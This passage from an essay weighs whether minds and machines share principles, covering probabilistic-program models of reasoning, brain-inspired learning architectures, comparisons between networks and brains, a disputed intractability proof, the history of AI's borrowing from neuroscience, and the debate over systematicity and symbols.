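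Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded physical language understanding with probabilistic programs and simulated worlds*, tested this on descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table. People had to say whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off if something bumped the table. The system answered in four steps:

1. A program invents tables with up to eight stacks of blocks, choosing each stack's colour, height and position at random.
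2. A language model translates each sentence into code. For "There are no red blocks on the right edge", the code throws out every table that has one there.
3. A physics simulator of the kind used in video games bumps the remaining tables and counts the fallen blocks.
4. The system converts the counts into answers from 1 (definitely more red) to 7 (definitely more yellow).

Across 64 descriptions and 160 people, the system's answers accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings. They were closer to people's answers than those the same language model gave directly. But that model, OpenAI's Codex, is now several years old, and the researchers themselves wrote the program for the tables and the meanings of words such as "tall". The result shows that this kind of built-in structure can make a weak language model reason more like people.

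In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had a language model write more of the program. Their system builds a small model for each new question, with only the factors that seem relevant. They tested it on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, in which people judged how strong an athlete was or who would win next. In one experiment, they added details that other participants had invented, such as an athlete who had just had an energy drink. The system's answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. They were also closer to people's answers than the language model's own were, even when the language model reasoned in words first.

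This suggests a response to the frame problem. Dennett's third robot got stuck listing everything it should ignore. A language model can instead recall a few relevant considerations without bringing up the rest. The program built from those considerations is also small enough to run with little computing power, which fits the theory of limited computation.

Both experiments measured how closely a system resembles people, but an engineer would also want to know how often it is right. Tenenbaum acknowledges that in every subject where his group's models predict people's reasoning very well, cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code. He does not know how anything like that code gets into people's heads, and a machine that developed as a child does would have to acquire it without a programmer.

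### Learning by watching and by acting

LeCun, who told Chalmers in 2017 that none of Marcus's ten elements had to be innate, has also drawn on cognitive science. With the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik, he has proposed a learning architecture based on how children and animals learn.

They think today's AI systems leave the management of learning to people. Engineers choose the data, train a network to predict text and then train it with rewards. After that, the network learns essentially nothing from use. A child, by contrast, might watch another child play with a toy, try it, and then go back to watching. Dupoux and colleagues want a machine to make these switches itself, and they divide the work among three parts:

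| Part | What it does | Example in children | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Learns to predict by observing | Between 6 and 12 months, babies get better at hearing the sounds of their own language and worse at foreign ones | Cannot go and get the data it needs, and struggles to tell causes from coincidences |
| System B | Learns by acting and seeing what happens, as in reward learning, a method with roots in animal research | Babies learn to walk by trial and error, after stages of rolling and crawling | Needs many attempts and a clear measure of success |
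| System M | Switches between the other two and chooses what they learn from | Unsure children explore or ask for help | Exists only as a sketch |

The two kinds of learning can make up for each other's weaknesses. System A can supply a world model, so System B can plan and needs fewer attempts. System B can move around and collect better data for System A. System M would monitor simple signals, such as uncertainty and prediction error, and connect or disconnect the other parts accordingly.

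System M would stay fixed throughout the machine's life, so it would be innate. In animals, the equivalent includes detectors for a few important things, such as faces. Infants' preference for faces seems to be a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. LeCun has therefore accepted more innate machinery than he proposed in 2017, though still no innate concepts.

Programmers would not write System M by hand either. As in Zador's account of evolution, an outer loop would adjust the learners' starting state over many simulated lives, using environments and a measure of success provided by the designers. This would take a great deal of computation, because the outer loop gets only one result from each complete life. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives with millions of observations each, or at least a trillion observations in total. They call the architecture a tentative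 blueprint and think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away, so it is not yet evidence that the principles work.

### Cognitive dark matter

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose changing the training data rather than the architecture. The title refers to brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Their six examples are monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategies, learning throughout life, coming up with new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. Text usually records the results of these processes but not the processes themselves, so a network trained on text has little chance to learn them.

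Mineault and colleagues draw part of their evidence from how AI agents fail on long tasks. They compare the length of task that a system completes half the time with the length it completes four times out of five. If the risk of a fatal mistake were constant throughout a task, the second length would be 32 per cent of the first. It is about 20 per cent for leading models since GPT-4 and about 4 per cent for people, which means that the risk falls much more steeply for people than for models as a task goes on. Meanwhile, the length that models complete half the time has grown from 4 minutes to 16 hours. They conclude that models make fewer mistakes than before but still lack people's ability to notice mistakes and recover from them.

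Differences in skill could also explain the figures. If some of the people were much more skilled than others, the weaker ones would fail early and the stronger ones would carry on, so the risk would appear to fall even if nobody recovered.

Mineault and colleagues propose three kinds of training data that contain more of the missing processes. Researchers could fit models of thinking to large amounts of human behaviour and use the models to generate examples. They could record eye movements or ask people to think aloud, as Newell and Simon did to study the mind. They could also record brain activity during complex tasks. The largest brain datasets mostly cover vision and language, which AI systems already handle well.

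Nobody has yet shown that such data would fill the gaps. Mineault and colleagues suggest collecting about 500 hours of brain recordings before deciding whether to do more, and they admit that ordinary AI research may solve the problem first. In that case, they say, the recordings would still help scientists understand people.

### Networks that resemble brains

If minds and machines share principles, networks that learn a task well should resemble brains even though nobody designed them to. Researchers test this by showing the same pictures or sentences to a network and to people in a brain scanner. They use some of the items to find the weighted sum of the network's activity that best predicts each brain response, then check the prediction on the remaining items.

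Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) write in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* that networks for vision and language contain representations that capture many features of those in the brain. Tenenbaum reports that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicts responses in the brain's language areas, as well as the extra time people take to read a surprising sentence. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that the better a language model predicts the next word, the better it tends to predict brain responses. This suggests that learning to predict the next word pushes networks towards a brain-like solution.

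Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues disputed this kind of inference in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). They argued that most of these tests use large, uncontrolled sets of pictures in which many features occur together, so a network could predict the brain's responses using different features from those the brain uses. For example, cats in ordinary photographs have both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a network that recognizes fur could predict the activity of a brain area that responds to shape. The researchers called for experiments that change one feature at a time, and said that networks fail to reproduce many of the findings from such experiments.

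A well-known 2018 test by Robert Geirhos and colleagues supports them. It used pictures that combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People called the result a cat, while standard vision networks usually called it an elephant. Some much larger networks trained since then judge mainly by shape. But the networks in the original test were of the kind that had scored well at predicting brain responses, so a network can score well and still recognize objects very differently from people.

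Carvalho and Lampinen describe a more convincing kind of test. For years, researchers disagreed about whether the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain best known for its role in memory, also helps people pick the odd one out in a set of pictures. Damage to it impaired performance in some studies but not in others. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from those experiments through a vision network. They found that people needed the medial temporal lobe only when the network's representations were not enough to identify the odd one out. The network therefore predicted the effect of brain damage, which is much harder to do by accident.

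Even a real resemblance between machines and people may not come from a shared principle. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may resemble people because of their data. Machines also sometimes solve a problem differently from people. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the number game to o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, released in 2024. Given a single number, o1-mini rarely accepted any others, whereas people readily generalized. A Bayesian model without a prior fitted its answers better than the full Bayesian model did. Newer reasoning models may behave differently.

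### Whether the principles are too weak to guide design

The most serious objection is that a principle general enough to cover both minds and machines may give an engineer very little help. A learner can use Bayes's rule to weigh hypotheses, but the hypotheses and their priors have to come from somewhere else. Bayesian modellers have used grammars for language, networks of causes for causal reasoning, and other structures for other domains. In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum themselves call this proliferation "worrying" if the goal is a simple set of principles. They want to express all these models as probabilistic programs. Modellers would then share one language, but they could write almost any model in it and would still have to decide which one to write.

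Critics also suspect that a suitable prior could make any behaviour look rational. Given the examples 66 and 78, a modeller could explain people's liking for "even numbers" by making the prior of that hypothesis about ten times higher. Lake and colleagues tested this in 2026 by letting the priors of all 5,084 hypotheses in the model vary to fit people's answers. The correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. It reached 0.78 when they also let the likelihoods vary, which gave the model more than 500,000 adjustable numbers and removed Tenenbaum's assumption about random examples. The study shows that a Bayesian model with a definite likelihood can be wrong, as this one was. But the researchers needed data about people to find out how to improve it, because they could not work that out from the principle alone.

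The same study shows that requiring a machine to reason rationally determines little about its design. Before training on people's answers, the neural network had learned to copy Tenenbaum's Bayesian model. Its predictions correlated with the original's at 0.997, even though the Bayesian model has a list of rules and the network has 30 million weights. This fits Griffiths and colleagues' view that symbols may describe the problems minds solve without being what minds use to solve them.

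General learning may also produce rational inference without help from cognitive science. Mineault and colleagues say that training a network to predict the next word implicitly trains it to make Bayesian inferences with suitable priors. If so, rational inference helps explain why scaling up works, and engineers have less reason to build it in.

The principle is more useful when it gives a machine a specific quantity to maximize. One such quantity is information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty. Suppose a shop assistant knows a customer wants one of eight equally likely products. A yes-or-no question that splits them four and four gives one bit of information. A question about a single product gives only 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will probably be no.

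Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a shopping assistant that uses a language model to suggest questions and then asks the one with the highest expected information gain. It asked more informative questions than language models that chose questions by themselves and was more likely to find the product the customer wanted, so the principle improved the design in this case. However, the assistant had a finite list of products. A machine that has to form its own hypotheses needs another source for them, and in the researchers' other experiments that source was a language model trained on human text.

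## The case for separate fields, and the record of borrowing between them

The search for shared principles has critics in both fields. Many engineers think they can build intelligent machines without studying minds. Some cognitive scientists think the machines engineers build are useless as models of minds. The first view could be right and the second wrong, since a machine designed without any help from psychology could still turn out to work like a person.

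### Birds and aircraft

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in typed conversation. Patrick Hayes, who had described the frame problem with McCarthy, argued with Kenneth Ford in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that this was a bad goal for AI, much as imitating birds had been a bad way to learn to fly. Inventors succeeded once they studied how air moves over a wing, and the aircraft they built do not flap their wings. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, adds that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that could fool a pigeon.

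The record of what the Wright brothers learned from birds is mixed. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers balanced their gliders and their 1903 aeroplane by twisting the wings with cables. They worked out the shape of the wings in a wind tunnel, without help from birds. Orville wrote in 1941 that he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds.

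The usual reply to the analogy is that copying feathers was a mistake, but the Wrights still needed a science of lift, and the same science applies to birds. Hayes and Ford could accept this, since they wanted AI researchers to study intelligence as a general phenomenon. The disagreement is about where to look for the principles. The Wrights could change the curve of a model wing and measure the lift. If AI researchers can do the same by changing a network and training it again, they may find whatever principles exist without drawing on psychology.

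Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, discusses the jibe that brain-inspired computing amounts to "gluing feathers to the wings of an airplane". No bird can carry hundreds of people across the Pacific, but pigeons delivered small items for centuries, a job no aircraft could do until drones. Olin-Ammentorp thinks large AI models, like airliners, are powerful and expensive and leave some niches empty.

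Energy use separates people from language models less clearly than the models' need for somebody to write the prompt. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a person talks at 100 to 300 words a minute. At 200 words a minute and two tokens (the pieces of words that language models handle) per word, that is about 3 joules per token. Olin-Ammentorp finds that language models on ordinary chips already use about as much energy per token as people, or less. But a person has to notice a problem before writing a prompt about it. A driver who hears a rumble from the front right wheel has picked it out from the traffic, the weather and the car's usual noises before there is any question to type.

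### Predicting people and explaining them

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) want AI products kept out of cognitive science, but they want AI back as a source of formal models and proofs. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they accept that thinking may be a form of computation. They reject what they call "makeism", the belief that building a mind would be enough to explain it. Many different procedures can sort a list of numbers, and a brain, a computer or a system of water pipes could carry them out. Building a machine that sorts as well as a person therefore does little to explain how the person sorts.

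Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest returned to the subject in 2026 with *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which says the two disciplines should keep working together but watch for traps. In a Radboud University release about the article, they compare AI models to tide tables, which let people predict high tide long before anyone knew that the moon causes it, but which don't explain the tides.

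This is a good objection to anyone who treats accurate prediction as proof of a shared mechanism, but it is weaker against researchers who experiment on their models. Nobody can use a tide table to find out what would happen if the moon were half as heavy, but a researcher can damage or retrain a network and compare the result with people. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues, for example, used a vision network to help work out when damage to the medial temporal lobe would matter, which is more than a table could do. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves accept simulations as computerized thought experiments, as long as nobody mistakes the model for the mind.

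### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

More ambitiously, they claim that nobody can produce a human-like mind by machine learning in a realistic amount of time, and they offer a mathematical proof.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some procedure solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². If no such procedure exists, the problem is intractable. For an input of size 100, a procedure that takes n² steps finishes in 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would keep a computer that does a billion steps a second busy for about 40 trillion years.

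Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to learn human behaviour from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer works under very generous conditions:

- The examples contain no errors or bias.
- Any learning method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- Some program within the engineer's size limit is certain to behave as required.
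- The method needs to succeed only some of the time.
- The resulting program *A* needs to do only slightly better than chance.

The last condition has an exact form:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation of *n* bits, *B* is the set of possible behaviours, *B_s* is the set of those a person might show in that situation, and ε(n) is a small margin that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If people might choose two of eight possible behaviours, guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. With a margin of 1/n and situations of 1,000 bits, a program that is right 25.1 per cent of the time would pass.

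The proof connects this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. In the puzzle, a source produces strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label from its string, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin. The solver has to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara's work of 2022 implies that no fast procedure can do this in general, on the standard assumption that the hard problems in the class NP have no fast solutions. The rest of the argument goes like this:

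1. Suppose that a fast method could always solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give this method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
5. All these steps are fast, so they would solve the puzzle quickly. Nobody can do that, so the method in step 1 cannot exist.

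Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades can only be a "decoy", something that looks human in casual tests but fails careful ones. They think improvements will not help, because such a system will stay "off by light-years". They extend this to single abilities such as language and perception, arguing that each already has to cope with an unlimited range of situations.

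### Where the proof stops short

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the mistake in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn what people do, but the strings in the puzzle have no connection with people, so a method that learns very well from human behaviour might fail on them. The step works only if the method has to learn from any source of examples that a computer can simulate quickly. The theorem then amounts to the claim that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

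To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of the ImageNet pictures. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that no network can learn to label those pictures, which networks have done since 2012. It would likewise rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial. Some problems that are hard in the worst case have easy special cases, and a theorem about the worst case does not establish whether learning human behaviour is one of them.

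This also undermines the claim to have found a minimum difficulty for the real task. Perfect data and a low pass mark make Dr. Ingenia's problem easier than an actual engineer's, but having to cope with every possible source makes it harder. Nobody has shown that the first effect is larger.

The proof does hold a lesson that the No Free Lunch theorem lacks, because it can't be answered by pointing out that real data is simple. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a simple pattern may exist and still be impossible to find in practice. For example, a short cipher program can produce output that looks random to anyone without the key, and a preference for simplicity doesn't help a learner find the pattern.

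The question, then, is whether much of human behaviour is as hard to learn to predict as the output of a cipher. Some of it might be, because people can carry out complicated algorithms. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory, so they usually need pen and paper for this, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps has a much easier job. No learner could predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but a machine doesn't have to do that to count as human-like.

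Language models also pose a difficulty for the argument. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 letters, so a program that replied at random would almost never say anything a person might say. Language models do so constantly, so they clear the formal pass mark by an enormous margin. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that the theorem is about growth and allows for success in trivially simple situations, but they would then have to count ordinary conversation as trivially simple. Children also learn to behave like people by watching people. The theorem doesn't rule them out, because a child has to learn from only one world, and the same is true of a machine.

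As Guerzhoy says, none of this proves that learning from data will produce a human-like mind. A repaired proof would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and allow for learners whose biases suit that behaviour. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke, such as intractability or lack of capacity, and uses the original proof as an example of a flaw that becomes clear when an argument is stated formally.

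### What AI took from brains and behaviour

The engineers' claim that they can do without the study of minds is partly about history. Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI* quotes a 2023 paper by Zador and others that took the opposite view and called neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. People who defend that view usually cite convolution, reward learning and the connectionism of the 1980s.

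Convolution is the clearest case of borrowing. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge in one place, while complex cells responded to the same edge anywhere within a small area. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a network whose layers alternate between units of these two types. Momennejad (2022), in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, calls it the grandparent of modern convolutional networks.

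Engineers added a lot to what they borrowed from neuroscience. Convolution copies connection strengths from one neuron to another, which the brain has no known way of doing. LeCun trained his networks with backpropagation, which did not come from the research on cat vision. AlexNet, the network that made convolution famous in 2012, also needed graphics chips and over a million labelled pictures. Its error rate in that year's ImageNet contest was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

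It is also unclear how much Hubel and Wiesel's cat recordings contributed to AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* describes the "Pandemonium" model, which Oliver Selfridge proposed around the time Hubel and Wiesel were starting. The model consists of layers of shouting demons. To read an "A", some demons look for its left stem, while others listen for them and look for the place where the stems meet. Selfridge reached the idea of layers that detect larger and larger features without the recordings. AI might have developed something like convolution without them too, though perhaps later.

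Momennejad traces the reward learning framework mostly to the early psychology of trial and error, such as Edward Thorndike's experiments in the 1890s. Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats gradually escaped faster, and he concluded that a satisfying result strengthens the action before it.

Later animal research supplied a more precise problem. If a dog has learned that a light means food, and a bell then comes before the light without any food, the dog may start to salivate at the bell. Rescorla and Wagner's rule can't explain this, because the bell has never come with food. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto wanted a theory that could, and the finding helped to shape temporal-difference learning, in which the dog responds to the bell because the bell gains value from the light that follows it.

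The other half of reinforcement learning came from the mathematics of control. In the 1950s Richard Bellman showed how to plan a series of decisions by treating the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the value of the best situation it leads to. In 1989 Christopher Watkins combined this with learning by trial and error in a method called Q-learning, which DeepMind later used for its Atari network. Experiments on dogs had not shown how to do this with a network of millions of weights.

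In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland called their version of connectionism parallel distributed processing. They proposed that a mind spreads each concept over many units. Ten units can represent only ten things if each unit stands for one thing, but they can form 1,024 patterns of on and off. A network that represents things as patterns tends to treat things with similar patterns alike.

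The units in artificial neural networks go back to 1943, when McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as switches that are either on or off. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that this is "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. An artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one real neuron. The idea that learning consists of changing connections has held up better. It owes much to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who suggested in 1949 that the brain strengthens the pathways it uses.

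Backpropagation made deep networks trainable. It starts with the error in the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each weight would have reduced that error. The method is an application of calculus, and Quanta Magazine, which credits it to Paul Werbos, notes that the idea was not directly based on neuroscience. But Rumelhart and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, with Ronald Williams, made it famous in 1986 because they wanted networks that formed their own inner representations, as minds seem to, while most AI researchers were writing rules. This is the best example of AI gaining from contact with cognitive science, which brought it people working on a question that was then unfashionable.

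### Advances that owed the mind little

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation. The leading networks for text read words one after another, which made poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. A transformer processes all the words in parallel. For each word, it scores the other words for relevance and averages their information, weighted by those scores. The researchers called this "attention", a word from psychology, but they used the method for its speed and accuracy.

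Scaling drew even less on the study of people. In 2020 Kaplan, a physicist by background, and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how well they predicted text. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell smoothly as a power of the computation used in training, by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase. They could then estimate how well a larger model would predict text before training it.

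Lampinen writes in *What cognitive science can learn from AI* that larger and richer experience has strongly driven the last ten years of progress in AI, and he connects the idea to well-established findings about people. Cognitive scientists might therefore have anticipated it, but AI researchers mostly learned it by training bigger networks on more data.

The flight analogy therefore fits the period since about 2012 much better than the decades before it. Even Momennejad, who wants closer ties between the fields, says that neuroscience now influences AI less often, partly because of scale and commercial incentives. Some small borrowing continues. Noise too faint for people to notice can make convolutional networks misread a picture, and researchers have made the networks more robust to it by sampling pictures unevenly, as the retina does.

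### Methods instead of findings

Lampinen, who works in both fields, offers an explanation for this record in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*. He writes that cognitive science has helped his AI research mainly through its techniques, such as careful experimental design, attention to rival explanations, and rational analysis, which explains a behaviour as a sensible response to the conditions that produced it. He says very little of the help came from facts about how the brain computes.

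His main example is in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers had previously produced this ability on purpose by putting several examples of each category into every training step and repeatedly reshuffling the labels, so that a network could not succeed by memorizing them. Language models acquired it from ordinary text, which is not arranged this way.

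Lampinen's colleague Stephanie Chan, a computational neuroscientist by training, suspected that two familiar properties of language were responsible. One is Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If the most common word makes up 6 per cent of a text, the second makes up about 3 per cent and the thousandth about 0.006 per cent. The other is burstiness. A rare surname may hardly ever appear on the internet, but once it appears in a letter, it will probably appear there again.

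There are too many rare words to memorize easily, and a rare word's earlier appearance in a document is a good guide to its next one. Together these properties make in-context learning useful. Chan tested this by training networks from scratch on artificial data in which she could vary each property, and found that the two were enough to produce in-context learning. She also varied how steeply frequency falls with rank. The networks best balanced memorizing common items and learning new ones when the steepness was about the same as in nearly all human languages.

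The example supports Lampinen, though less clearly than he suggests. Zipf's law is itself a finding, and Chan could use it because linguists had already counted the words. Her group also found that transformers learned in context from such data while older recurrent networks did not, so the model's design mattered too. The study also explained an ability that language models already had.

Another of his examples did improve a system. Developmental psychologists have long thought that explanations shape what children learn. Lampinen's group gave learning agents tasks that were very hard to learn from rewards alone, and agents that also learned to produce explanations in words could master them. True statements that were irrelevant at the time did not help, so extra language alone was not enough. Both the idea and this kind of control condition came from psychology.

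These cases come from one researcher, mostly from his own group, so they are better evidence of what a cognitive scientist can do inside an AI laboratory than of how much the whole field has gained. A survey that traced the origins of widely used AI methods would be stronger evidence of the field's gains.

### What a cost of separation would look like

Nobody can test whether AI would have advanced faster if the fields had stayed joined for the last forty years. The evidence people most often cite that separation held AI back is that humans need far less data to learn. Tania Lombrozo, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts* that people are still the most efficient learners for many tasks, and that understanding how they manage it will help to build better AI. That may well be true, but a gap between people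 and machines shows only that there is something to discover. To show that separation held AI back, one would also need evidence that cognitive scientists already know how people learn so efficiently, or would have found out sooner with help from AI researchers.

A controlled comparison would be more informative. Two teams could get the same data and computing power, with one adding a mechanism taken from research on people, and the comparison should then be repeated with ten and a hundred times the resources. If the advantage disappeared, as convolution's did, working without the mechanism would have lost AI some time and money but no lasting ability, as Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" would predict. If the advantage held steady or grew, working without the mechanism would be a real loss. Current proposals for systems based on human cognition have mostly been tested on a small scale, often for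 how closely they resemble people.

Separation may also have left AI researchers with a poor understanding of what they had built. Vision networks had been winning contests for about six years when Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed them pictures of cats with elephant skin and found that they relied on texture. Setting two cues against each other is a standard technique in research on human perception, and someone could have tried it on AlexNet in 2012. Training the networks on pictures with misleading textures made them rely more on shape and cope better with distorted images.

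One case can't show how common such delays are. Experimental psychologists could take a random sample of published claims about what AI systems can do and test each one with the control conditions they would require in a study of people. If a large share of the claims failed, and the failures led to repairs that worked, that would be good evidence that separation has held back AI research.

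## Whether neural networks need built-in symbols to combine ideas

Compositionality is the ability to build and understand new combinations from known parts and the way they fit together. A person who has just learned the verb "to blick" can immediately understand "don't blick twice". Some critics say that neural networks can't do this reliably unless designers build in symbol manipulation. Marcus's simplest argument for this view uses the task of copying a binary number, which almost any computer program can do.

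### Learning to copy

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes a network trained on four binary numbers, 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each paired with itself as the output. People quickly see that the output equals the input, so they expect 1111 to give 1111. The network is a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It correctly copies some numbers it hasn't seen, such as 1110, but it turns 1111 into 1110 and 0011 into 0010.

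All the training numbers end in 0, and the way training adjusts the weights explains the rest. The change in a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that the link comes from, multiplied by an error signal at the unit it goes to. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the error signal is 0.5, a link from a unit with activity 1 changes by 0.05, and a link from a unit with activity 0 doesn't change at all. This matters for the last digit at both ends of the network:

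- The last input unit was always 0, so its outgoing weights never changed. They still have the random values they started with.
- The correct value of the last output unit was always 0, so training adjusted its incoming weights until it stayed at 0 whatever the other digits were.

When the network is given 1111, the last input unit is active for the first time, but training has not made its weights useful, and the last output stays at 0. Training adjusts the weights into each output unit using only that unit's error, so learning to copy the first three digits doesn't teach the network to copy the fourth. Marcus found that adding more or larger layers did not help.

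Marcus (2003) reported in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, that the problem also affects units that have had plenty of training. He gave a network an extra input unit that signalled whether to copy a binary number or to invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained the network to invert all 16 four-digit numbers, then to copy, using only numbers with a 0 in one particular place. It still could not copy 1111. In a similar test with words, a network trained on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

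Marcus accepts that the network's answer is a sound induction, since every example ended in 0, but many other answers also fit the examples. Even if a learner knows the right output for all eight even numbers and assumes that different inputs have different outputs, it can still pair the eight odd numbers with the eight remaining outputs in 40,320 ways (8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1). Copying is only one of them. People choose copying because they treat the four digit positions alike, an inductive bias the network lacks.

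Marcus and his colleagues found signs of a similar bias in seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to sequences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then heard new syllables, some in the same pattern ("wo fe wo") and some in another ("wo fe fe"), and attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern. Because all the test syllables were new, the infants must have noticed which positions matched. Marcus cites later work suggesting that even newborns can do something like this. These results are good evidence that infants are sensitive to repetition from early on, but noticing a repeated sound requires much less than a general ability to apply rules to variables.

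### Sharing weights instead of adding symbols

Designers can fix the copying network without adding anything that looks like a symbol. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) repeated the test with five-digit numbers, training on the even ones and testing on the odd ones. A plain network failed, but a convolutional network succeeded and could copy numbers of any length. Because convolution shares its weights across positions, what the network learns at one position applies to all of them.

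*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) explains that people find copying so easy because they use the obvious correspondence between each position in the input and a position in the output. A fully connected network is insensitive to this correspondence, so copying is just one of many possible mappings for it. If the inputs and outputs used different numbers of unrelated symbols, there would be no single "copy" rule to find.

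Marcus could reasonably count the convolutional network as evidence for his view. A computer copies a variable by applying the same operation to each of its digits, and he holds that a network whose weights do this is implementing the rule. Even a single input unit connected to a single output unit copies any number if the weight is 1 and doubles it if the weight is 2. He argues that the usual training often fails to find rules from limited examples, and has never claimed that networks cannot represent them. The remaining question is whether a network that follows a rule is an alternative to symbol manipulation or a case of it.

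### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had already pressed this question in 1988, when connectionism was newly popular. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued as follows:

1. Nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". In the same way, anybody who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. This property is called systematicity.
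2. It needs an explanation. Someone who learned English by memorizing a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that it is raining.
3. If thoughts have parts, as sentences do, the explanation is simple. The two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can form one can form the other.
4. In a connectionist network, what represents a thought has no parts of this kind. A network could represent that John loves the girl and have no means of representing the reverse.
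5. If minds were such networks, it would be a mystery why they are all systematic.
6. Designers could build a network whose representations have parts and whose processes depend on how the parts are arranged. But that network would be manipulating symbols, and connectionism would only explain how the brain implements them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore argued that connectionist networks either fail to be systematic or merely implement a symbol system. They made the same argument about reasoning. A network could infer "John went to the store" from a sentence about two people or four, but not from one about three. They thought human minds don't have gaps like that, and were willing to bet that animals' minds don't either. An animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square above the triangle should also be able to learn to pick the one with the triangle above the square.

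Step 3 of the argument has a weakness, because symbols make systematicity easy but don't guarantee it. A programmer could write a symbolic grammar that allows "John" only before the verb, and it would accept "John loves the girl" and reject "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that a symbolic theory would need a special restriction to produce such a gap, while a network could have one by default. Their argument is therefore that symbols explain systematicity more naturally, which is weaker than a proof.

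Dismissing a network as "merely" implementing a symbol system makes sense for a psychologist who wants to know what kind of process thinking is, but for an engineer, a network that has learned to manipulate symbols is a success, whatever it implements. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that their view is neutral between nativism and empiricism, so even if they were right about the structure of thought, it doesn't follow that designers must build that structure in.

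### Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma by showing that a pattern of activity can have parts without containing symbols. *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987) describes his method, the tensor product representation. It assigns one list of numbers to each role, such as the one who loves or the one who is loved, and another to each thing that can fill a role. It then multiplies each filler's list by its role's list and adds up the results.

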